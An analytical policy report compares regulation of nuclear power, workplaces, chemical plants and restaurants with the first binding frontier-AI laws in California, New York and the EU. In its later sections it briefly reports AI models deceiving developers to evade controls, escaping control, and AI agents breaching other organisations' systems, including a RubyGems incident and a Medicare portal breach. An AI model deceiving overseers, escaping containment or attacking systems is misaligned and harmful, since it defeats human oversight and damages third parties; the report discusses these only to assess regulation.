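The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry must pay the public after an accident and requires it to have the money available. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a 5% surcharge, the total available comes to about $16.3 billion for one accident.

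The owners owe nothing above that amount, and Congress decides whether to pay the remaining victims. Congress has extended the system to the end of 2065. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the total in 1987 at only about $660 million.

No American accident has come close to the current liability limit. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island totaled about $71 million. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

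The economist Heyes argues that the Act has largely removed individual owners' liability for damage outside the plant. In a hypothetical example, an owner worth $10 billion has one reactor, and an accident there does $90 billion of damage to other people.

| Arrangement | What the owner loses to victims' claims | What victims receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary liability, no insurance | $10 billion | $10 billion |
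| Price–Anderson | About $0.17 billion, plus its regular premiums | Up to $16.3 billion, or more if Congress agrees |
| Compulsory insurance for the full loss | Its premiums and any deductible | $90 billion |

Supporters of the Act have a point about compensation, since victims in the example receive more than the owner could have paid. But the owner has much less to lose than under ordinary liability, which is already too weak a deterrent because of the judgment-proof problem. The owner would pay the same $0.17 billion if the accident happened at someone else's reactor.

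Regulation can have a large effect on a particular precaution. Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* describes filters that remove radioactivity from the gas operators release to relieve pressure in an emergency. European regulators began requiring them after Three Mile Island, but American and Japanese regulators did not. At Fukushima, unfiltered gas contaminated so much land that about 100,000 people had to move away for years.

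NRC staff estimated that filters would cost $15–20 million per reactor. If a $20 million filter would prevent $90 billion of damage, it would be worth buying if the chance of needing it over the reactor's life were more than about 1 in 4,500. An owner who would lose only $170 million to victims' claims, and who considered only those claims, would buy it only if the chance were above 12%.

Real owners have other reasons to be careful, because an accident also destroys the reactor and could lead the government to close the other reactors. Even so, American companies considered the filters too expensive. NRC staff recommended them after Fukushima, but the commissioners did not require them, so the regulator did not correct the weak incentive in this case.

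The cap also complicates the free-market case against nuclear regulation. A writer for the free-market foundation FEE told Congress that the cap distorts decisions about nuclear power, and Bradley wants to repeal it. Repeal would give owners more reason to be careful, but they still couldn't lose more than they are worth. If the NRC were weakened at the same time, nobody would be responsible for reducing much of the danger of a very large accident.

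### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

The Price–Anderson Act gives every nuclear plant owner a stake in how carefully the others run their plants. An insurer that covers several AI developers would have a similar stake in how careful each of them is. Trout asks when such an insurer could do part of a regulator's work.

An insured developer has less reason to take care, as in Shavell's model. Economists call this moral hazard. But the insurer has a reason to prevent accidents. It can fund safety research, charge careless developers more, inspect them, make them pay part of any loss, or refuse to cover them. Insurance improves safety only if these measures reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it.

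Insurers have often failed to reduce harm. Some have underpriced risks to win customers, and others have settled for checklists that made little difference. Trout concludes that insurance can help most where market pressure is weakest, in catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer. For AI, Trout recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses. Trout would also encourage developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A single insurer would have no competitor to undercut, and it could fund safety research that benefits all its members.

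The law would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurance company that the developer owns and that covers nobody else. A captive would leave the risk inside the developer's corporate group, and no outsider would have a reason to check its precautions.

This would still be regulation, because a legislature would have to impose it. Trout does not expect the right kind of insurer to appear without government intervention. Unlike an ordinary minimum safety standard, it would let the insurer, whose own money is at risk, decide which precautions to demand. That could suit a technology that changes faster than an agency can write rules.

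Copying the nuclear system for AI would be difficult, though. The utilities that founded INPO mostly served separate territories, so they lost little by letting each other's engineers inspect their plants. AI developers compete directly and would be reluctant to let a rival's staff inspect their work. An insurer could hire independent evaluators such as METR instead, but the insurer would need the right to see everything that affects the risk.

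AI developers may also be less afraid than nuclear operators that one company's accident will ruin the whole industry. Taylor and Wolak point out that countries can replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity, so one accident threatens every operator. Banks have less to fear from each other's failures, because people regard finance as essential. If governments come to see AI as essential too, developers may expect their industry to survive a terrible accident.

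A mutual insurer with $20 billion could not pay the damages from a $10 trillion disaster, so it would have too little incentive to prevent one. It would still push for precautions that also prevent smaller disasters, such as better containment. A danger that could arise only in the largest accidents would need a regulator.

### Deaths from the energy that replaced nuclear power

Rules that made reactors safer could still have increased total deaths if they made reactors so expensive that people kept burning coal. Our World in Data publishes estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima.

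| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
| --- | --- |
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If coal supplies that electricity instead, these figures imply about 190 more deaths every year, or about 22 if gas does. A rule that stops the reactor from being built saves lives only if

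*q · D > d · E*

where *q* is the amount by which the rule reduces the yearly chance of a disaster, *D* the number of people a disaster would kill, *d* the deaths per terawatt-hour from the replacement and *E* the electricity the reactor would have produced. Suppose a disaster would kill 10,000 people. The rule would have to reduce the yearly chance of one by about 2 percentage points if coal replaced the reactor, or 0.2 points if gas did. The world has had two very large releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation, which is a rate of about 0.01% a year.

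On these numbers, a rule that replaced a reactor with coal would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it prevented every nuclear disaster. But the coal figure is too high for modern American plants. Henneman and colleagues (2023) attributed about 1,600 American deaths in 2020 to fine particles from coal plants, or roughly 2 per terawatt-hour, after regulators had forced many plants to clean up or close. The comparison also leaves out the cost of evacuating land contaminated by nuclear accidents and nuclear power's advantage over coal on climate change.

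The number of reactors that safety rules prevented is much less certain. Tighter standards raised construction costs in the 1970s, but interest rates also rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than power companies had expected, and the companies were already cancelling orders before Three Mile Island. The FEE writer, who favours free markets, rejects the claim that regulation and public fear are what hold nuclear power back.

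This objection is about total harm and doesn't show that the rules made reactors less safe. It applies to AI only if a strict rule would leave people using something more dangerous for the same purpose, such as a less careful developer's model. Weak rules can also push people toward more dangerous alternatives, because the Three Mile Island accident turned many Americans against nuclear power. A duty to tell every operator about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse would have cost very little and might have prevented that accident.

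## Workplaces, chemical plants and restaurants

Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that Hausman had to study smaller malfunctions instead. Workplace injuries, toxic emissions and food poisoning are common enough for researchers to compare firms that faced more regulatory pressure with similar firms that faced less. Some of these comparisons come close to a controlled experiment. But the firms all operated under safety or pollution laws, so the studies test the effects of inspections, publicity and voluntary standards, and don't show what would happen without any law.

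### Random workplace inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes and enforces American workplace safety rules. OSHA covers about 8 million workplaces, but it and its state counterparts can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). OSHA concentrates on dangerous workplaces, so the ones it inspects have more injuries than those it doesn't. A researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that inspections cause accidents. Inspecting workplaces chosen at random avoids this problem.

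*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms in high-injury California industries that were randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms that had no inspection. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26%. The average cost per claim therefore fell by about 18%, which suggests that the inspections prevented serious injuries as well as minor ones. The researchers found no effect on employment, payroll, sales, credit ratings or survival, though a sample this size could miss a small effect.

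A review by the US Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, rated this evidence only moderate. The researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip selected firms.

The same three researchers later studied inspections that were properly randomised. OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme covered workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, and it often chose at random which ones to inspect. The researchers followed 13,251 of these workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that serious injuries fell by 3% over four years at the workplaces chosen for inspection. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the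 time, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The 3% understates the effect of an actual inspection, because OSHA visited only about 80% of the workplaces it chose and later visited 24% of the others. A rough correction divides the effect by the difference between those shares:

*3% ÷ (0.80 − 0.24) ≈ 5.4%*

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate a larger effect, 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The 3% figure is better evidence of whether inspections work at all, because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance.

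Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used another feature of the same programme. OSHA put workplaces with injury rates above a cutoff on its main inspection list, and those just above the cutoff should differ little from those just below it. The effect of an inspection is then

*(injury rate just above − injury rate just below) ÷ (share inspected just above − share inspected just below)*

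Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by about 23 percentage points. Li and Singleton estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers, or about 20%. The estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, and the evidence was weaker outside manufacturing and for a broader measure of injuries.

Not every study found an improvement. Li and Singleton write that most earlier research found little or no effect. A 2016 report by Summit Consulting used a similar cutoff method on data from 2007 alone and found no clear effect. Li and Singleton got much the same result when they used only the 2007 data.

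| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect of an inspection on injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levine and colleagues | Random inspections in California against similar firms | 9.4% fewer |
| Federal lottery, planned analysis | Chosen workplaces against those not chosen | 4–5% fewer, possibly chance |
| Johnson and colleagues | The same programme, over five years | 9% fewer |
| Li and Singleton | Workplaces just above and just below a cutoff | About 20% fewer |
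| Summit Consulting | A similar cutoff, 2007 data only | No clear effect |

Li and Singleton suggest that earlier research may have found weak results because fines are too low to matter or because OSHA's standards have little to do with how accidents happen. The second possibility resembles 1a3orn's complaint that safety staff end up working on the wrong problem. But if inspections had mainly pulled managers away from better precautions, they should have increased injuries, and none of the studies in the table found that they did.

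The benefit seems modest, but so is the cost to the government. A federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. If it prevented 0.8 serious injuries, the lowest estimate from the lottery, OSHA spent about $4,250 per injury prevented. This figure leaves out what employers spent to comply, and Li and Singleton think the costs to OSHA and employers offset the gains near their cutoff.

### Publicity about violations

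An inspection may also affect workplaces that the inspector never visits. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever violations led to a fine of at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to the magazine Safety+Health. Because fines below the threshold brought no press release, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) could compare what happened around workplaces fined just above and just below it.

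One press release led other workplaces nearby to improve their compliance by 73%, according to the building-trade magazine JLC. Johnson found that they also had fewer injuries, and that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections for the same improvement in compliance. At $3,400 each, those would cost more than $700,000. A press release costs almost nothing to write, but OSHA can issue one only after inspectors have found a violation and imposed a large fine, so publicity can increase the effect of enforcement but can't replace it.

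Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. An article by the American Economic Association notes that publicity may work less well as unions and local newspapers decline. It may also work less well when the people at risk are outsiders, who can't go on strike or resign.

### A voluntary standard without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices, such as working to reduce waste, but did not say how much waste a company had to cut.

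Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner faster than other chemical companies. A federal law already required manufacturers to report their toxic emissions, which gave them data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's emissions as

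*E = w₁ · e₁ + w₂ · e₂ + …*

where each *e* is the number of pounds of one chemical and *w* is a weight for how toxic it is. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared *E* with the emissions they would expect from a plant of the same size and type in the same year.

When the programme began, members polluted more than comparable companies and tended to be in dirtier parts of the industry. After 1990 the industry as a whole cleaned up faster than before, but members did not speed up. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, so they were cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

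Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The study also measured routine pollution, not the risk of a disaster like Bhopal, because accidents were too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance.

### Why poor performers might join

A voluntary standard can attract careless companies if outsiders can't tell how well its members perform. In an invented example, a clean company expects to lose $0.5 million to lawsuits and protests, and a dirty one expects to lose $5 million. Joining a voluntary programme costs $0.3 million and halves these losses, because membership makes a company look responsible. Only the dirty company joins, because membership reduces its losses by $2.5 million but would reduce the clean company's by only $0.25 million, which is less than the cost of joining.

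Now suppose auditors check the members, and the dirty company would have to spend $4 million cleaning up to pass. It no longer gains from joining, so membership becomes a reliable sign that a company is clean. The clean company will join if this prevents nearly all of its losses.

Economists call the first outcome adverse selection. King and Lenox add that a programme like this can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. This could make safety worse than having no programme, because customers and campaigners might otherwise have found the bad companies and put pressure on them.

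King and Lenox have stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it attracted polluters. The trade association existed long before the programme, so many of the first members had probably joined for other reasons. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

By 2002, the association had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks and pressure from either campaigners or the threat of regulation. The nuclear industry's INPO had a regulator's backing, which may explain much of the difference between its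 record and Responsible Care's.

### When companies keep their own promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act that had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. A plant that promises to reform just to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed.

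Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can help but can't replace enforcement, because the plants that most need to improve are the least likely to do it voluntarily. The plants chose whether to make a promise, so unmeasured differences between them may explain some of these results.

If AI companies behave similarly, a voluntary commitment made under political pressure may need closer monitoring than one a company made of its own accord.

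### Restaurant grades

Disclosure rules rely on customers to reward safer firms. In the best-known example, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards (A, B or C) in January 1998 for restaurants to display to customers. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

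Nearly 30 other places around the world later adopted restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates they identified. But the evidence for that fall did not hold up when they re-examined it with more data.

Jin and Leslie used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Longer records show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history peaked in the south of the state around 1994. Illness was therefore already falling when Los Angeles introduced grades. In neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades, the rate of reported salmonella cases fell 41% in 1998, compared with about 20% in Los Angeles County.

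To separate the effect of grading from other trends, the researchers compared food poisoning with other digestive illnesses, both in Los Angeles and elsewhere. The effect of grading is

*(food poisoning in LA − food poisoning elsewhere) − (other illness in LA − other illness elsewhere)*

where each term is the change in the logarithm of hospital admissions after January 1998. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the figures are

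*(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01*

which is effectively zero. Jin and Leslie's original model assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, though one was falling and the other rising. Applied to the same data, it gives −0.28, or a fall of about 24%. Ho and colleagues also ran the original model as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998. It showed the same apparent benefit, although none of them had changed its policy.

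In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that food poisoning had fallen in Los Angeles relative to northern and central California, but agreed that it had not fallen significantly relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that grading could explain the drop in illness only if it had an immediate and equal effect across a region of 55,000 square miles. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants and inspected each only once or twice a year, so even there the grades should have taken time to work. The outbreak is a much better explanation for the drop.

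The outbreak seems to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with salmonella testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures, which probably caused much of the drop in illness that Jin and Leslie credited to the grades. This fits Laufer's warning about rules that leave out suppliers, since making eggs safer probably mattered more than grading restaurants.

### What remains of the case for disclosure

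Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings about inspection scores and customers, so those still stand. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, also found that chain restaurants had an incentive to stay clean, because a dirty one could damage the whole brand. But franchised restaurants tended to rely on the chain's reputation without doing their share to protect it. Hygiene improved significantly once restaurants posted their grades, even though they already had reputations to protect. This is fairly direct evidence that businesses take less care when their customers have less information.

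However, scores can rise without kitchens getting cleaner. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83%, but some evidence suggests that inspectors became more lenient. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and found that grades in San Diego had become inflated and that inspectors in New York scored restaurants inconsistently. Grading also distorted how New York used its enforcement resources, so a disclosure rule can make other safety work worse.

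Later research is more favourable. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that found fewer salmonella infections after the city introduced grades. In San Francisco, *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut customers' interest in low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning cut it by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning.

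The reanalysis also does not rule out that the Los Angeles grades prevented some illness. In *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, Ho and colleagues explain that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for food poisoning, so even a sound study could miss a substantial effect. Grades probably make restaurants cleaner, but it is still uncertain whether they reduce illness among customers.

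### From common injuries to rare catastrophes

The evidence is strongest for random inspections and publicity about violations, both of which worked alongside fines. Responsible Care had neither outside checks nor real penalties, and its members improved no faster than other companies. These results support a rule that lets inspectors visit AI developers without warning and publish serious violations, and give less support to one that only asks developers to describe their own precautions.

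But the benefits may not extend to preventing catastrophes. An OSHA inspector can see that a machine guard is missing and order the employer to fit one. Inspectors at AI companies could check simple precautions, such as whether a system that should be offline can reach the internet, but experts don't agree on how to tell whether a model has dangerous goals.

A low rate of ordinary accidents can also be misleading. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that an agency that chooses workplaces by their injury rates will miss those with dangers that "have not yet caused grave harm". An AI regulator that looked only at past incidents would have the same problem.

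Researchers also couldn't repeat these experiments with catastrophes. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 1,500 harmful events in the uninspected group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. Injuries are common enough for that. But if each uninspected AI developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the group would need about 150,000 company-years to reach 1,500 catastrophes.

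A regulator could still learn something by choosing developers for inspection at random and then testing how well their containment and security work. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the experiment could detect only large differences. It would also measure precautions instead of catastrophes, so its value would depend on whether those precautions help prevent catastrophes.

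## Laws that bind frontier AI developers

The closest thing to an experiment is to compare developers' precautions before and after the first binding laws, because regulators have not inspected AI developers at random. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law on frontier developers took effect on 1 January 2026. If such rules usually backfire, precautions should have become worse after those dates, or at least improved more slowly than before.

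### What the laws require

California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish basic information about each new model they release and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not punish safety staff who report dangers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that large developers, those with revenue over $500 million in the previous year, have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework.

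The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines broadly. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a risk qualifies if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights and governs internal use of its models, according to the National Law Review.

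SB 53 makes a company's safety promises enforceable but mostly lets the company decide what to promise. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk or give any official the power to stop a release.

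New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

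The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, protect them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that EU officials can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, based on the models' capabilities.

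A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, and in most cases let outside experts test it. They have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but companies that refuse must still obey the Act.

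| Law | Who has the main duties | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models that pose systemic risk | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

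New York's law has not yet taken effect and the Illinois law is very new, so the before-and-after test depends almost entirely on California and the EU.

### Why the American laws rely on disclosure

Two think-tank studies defend the American approach for different reasons. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. It supports the laws partly because they hold developers to their safety commitments.

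In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 more as a way to gather evidence. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

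AEI's argument holds only if the commitments are worth enforcing, and Carnegie's holds only if someone checks them. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

The laws may also be modest because stricter ones failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared state bills up to June 2026. The most demanding bills made little progress, while those that matched what companies already did became law. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

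If a law mostly requires what companies already do, their behaviour should change little when it takes effect, which limits what the before-and-after test can show. Such a law could still be useful by preventing companies from cutting back on safety measures later.

### What changed in the published frameworks

Most leading Western developers had frameworks before any American law required one. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The law did little to bring these frameworks about, though it is now illegal for a large developer to withdraw one.

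Some companies' safety grades were also improving before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce AI risks, graded developers in July and December 2025. OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+. xAI and Meta each got a D both times. The EU's duties began between the two gradings, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September, so the companies may have been preparing for both laws. Grades would have to rise faster after January 2026 than they did in 2025 to count as evidence that SB 53 works.

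Google's safety documentation followed a similar pattern. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing its safety documentation, but published a safety report with Gemini 3 Pro that November. A similar delay would now break California law. Google improved before the law took effect, so it could have been preparing for the law, meeting European obligations or responding to criticism.

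Among companies, Anthropic has most clearly changed how it writes its frameworks. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older policy as a voluntary document. The pledge to pause that it dropped in February 2026 was in the voluntary policy. Anthropic kept its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce, which partly supports the prediction that companies promise less once their promises are legally enforceable. But it didn't have to delete those promises to comply, and SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a company makes them.

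A dispute over OpenAI shows why the exact wording of a developer's safety framework now matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune, that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

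Under SB 53, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, whereas before 2026 it could only have accused the company of breaking a promise. This gave OpenAI more reason to explain itself. A company can reduce the risk of such accusations in its next framework by promising less, or by stating precisely when each safeguard applies, which would help outsiders.

1a3orn's prediction that safety staff would drop useful work to satisfy a regulator is harder to test, because none of these laws requires developers to report how those staff spend their time. Researchers could ask the staff, or count how many publish safety research before and after a law takes effect, although companies also have commercial reasons to publish less.

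### Incidents that nobody had to report

Incident reporting is where these laws could add most to voluntary practice, but narrow definitions have limited the benefit so far.

The Institute for Law & AI describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI did not report it to the EU's AI Office, and has not said whether it reported the breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June. The institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the European duty is unclear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, lasting disruption to critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights, so whether an intrusion qualifies can depend on how much harm it did.

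California's definition has a similar gap. If a developer loses control of a model, the incident counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent could break into another company's computers without meeting either condition. Regulators need to know about these near misses because a similar failure in a more capable model could do much more damage.

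Even a well-designed duty will produce figures that are easy to misread. Let *N* be the number of incidents, *d* the share that developers detect and *s* the share of those that they report. The number of reports is

*R = N · d · s*

Suppose there are 100 incidents in the year before a law, and developers detect half of them and report a fifth of those they detect, which makes 10 reports. In the year after, there are 60 incidents, and developers detect 60% of them and report 80% of those they detect, which makes about 29 reports. Reports have nearly tripled although incidents have fallen by 40%, and a critic could cite the increase as evidence that the law made AI more dangerous.

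From 1 January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish annual summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The summaries will be anonymous and combine reports from all developers, so customers won't be able to use them to choose a safer company.

### Enforcement and the size of the fines

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, but California's attorney general has been building the capacity to enforce AI rules. Ho (2026), in *California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit*, writes that the office announced a dedicated AI programme in February, while it was investigating xAI over sexual images that the company's chatbot had made of people without their consent. That investigation concerned harm to individuals rather than catastrophic risk.

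The EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, which is too short a time to judge its enforcement.

Whether a penalty deters depends on its size as well as the chance of facing it. Let *F* be the fine and *π* the chance that the authorities discover a violation and prove it. A developer that thinks only about fines will take a required precaution if it costs less than

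*π · F*

Suppose a company has $20 billion in revenue and a 50% chance of a fine if it skips tests it promised to run. Under SB 53, the threat of a single fine would justify spending at most $500,000 on the tests. In Europe, the largest possible fine would be $600 million, which would justify spending up to $300 million. Alexander's estimate of $25 million for a year of testing lies between these two spending limits.

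The fine alone gives a large company little reason to obey SB 53, unless a court counts many separate violations. The law's effect depends more on reputation, on employees who can now report violations with legal protection, and on private lawsuits such as the one over the Hugging Face attack, which already cites SB 53. Most companies also try to obey laws even when the penalty for breaking them is small.

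### Products withheld and small firms burdened

In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe because regulation there was too unpredictable. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded European companies from using the multimodal versions. But both models came out before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and Meta's main concern in 2024 was reportedly data protection law. The episode shows that regulation can keep a model out of a market, but not that safety rules have done so.

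Withholding a product from California would be much less practical, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

The claim that these laws burden small firms is weak for now, because the frontier laws exempt nearly all startups. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, warns that an AI company could face 51 different laws on the same activity and that startups would suffer most. This is a reasonable worry about state AI laws in general.

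The European rules are more likely to reach small developers, because a startup could afford to train a model that crosses their threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, that training would cost about $14 million. Reaching the 10²⁶ threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. As chips get cheaper, more companies will cross both thresholds unless lawmakers raise them, though California's revenue test would still protect small companies from the heaviest duties.

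### Whether weak laws prevented stronger ones

Dickens worried that a weak law might use up politicians' interest in the problem, but their interest seems to have grown after SB 53. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois passed similar laws, and that in November 2026 California unveiled proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. SB 53 may not have led to the stronger proposals, since the summer's incidents would have increased demand for regulation anyway. But the later laws and proposals are evidence that a disclosure law doesn't satisfy that demand.

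A company could still try to use a weak federal law to keep out a stronger one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the main House bill and would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Hashim also fears that passing it would delay stronger rules. That risk depends largely on whether the bill overrides state law, because states could otherwise pass stronger rules themselves.

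### Why the comparison is weak

The main problem with the before-and-after test is that, unlike the workplace studies, it has no similar group for comparison. Nearly every American frontier developer came under SB 53 on the same day, and developers that the law doesn't cover because they are small or foreign differ from OpenAI in many other ways.

Between August 2025 and September 2026, the same companies became subject to European duties, the Californian law, federal testing agreements, an executive order, the threat of export controls and the White House Accord. Over the same period, their models became far more capable and some of their agents attacked other organisations. A developer that strengthened its security in autumn 2026 could have been responding to any of these.

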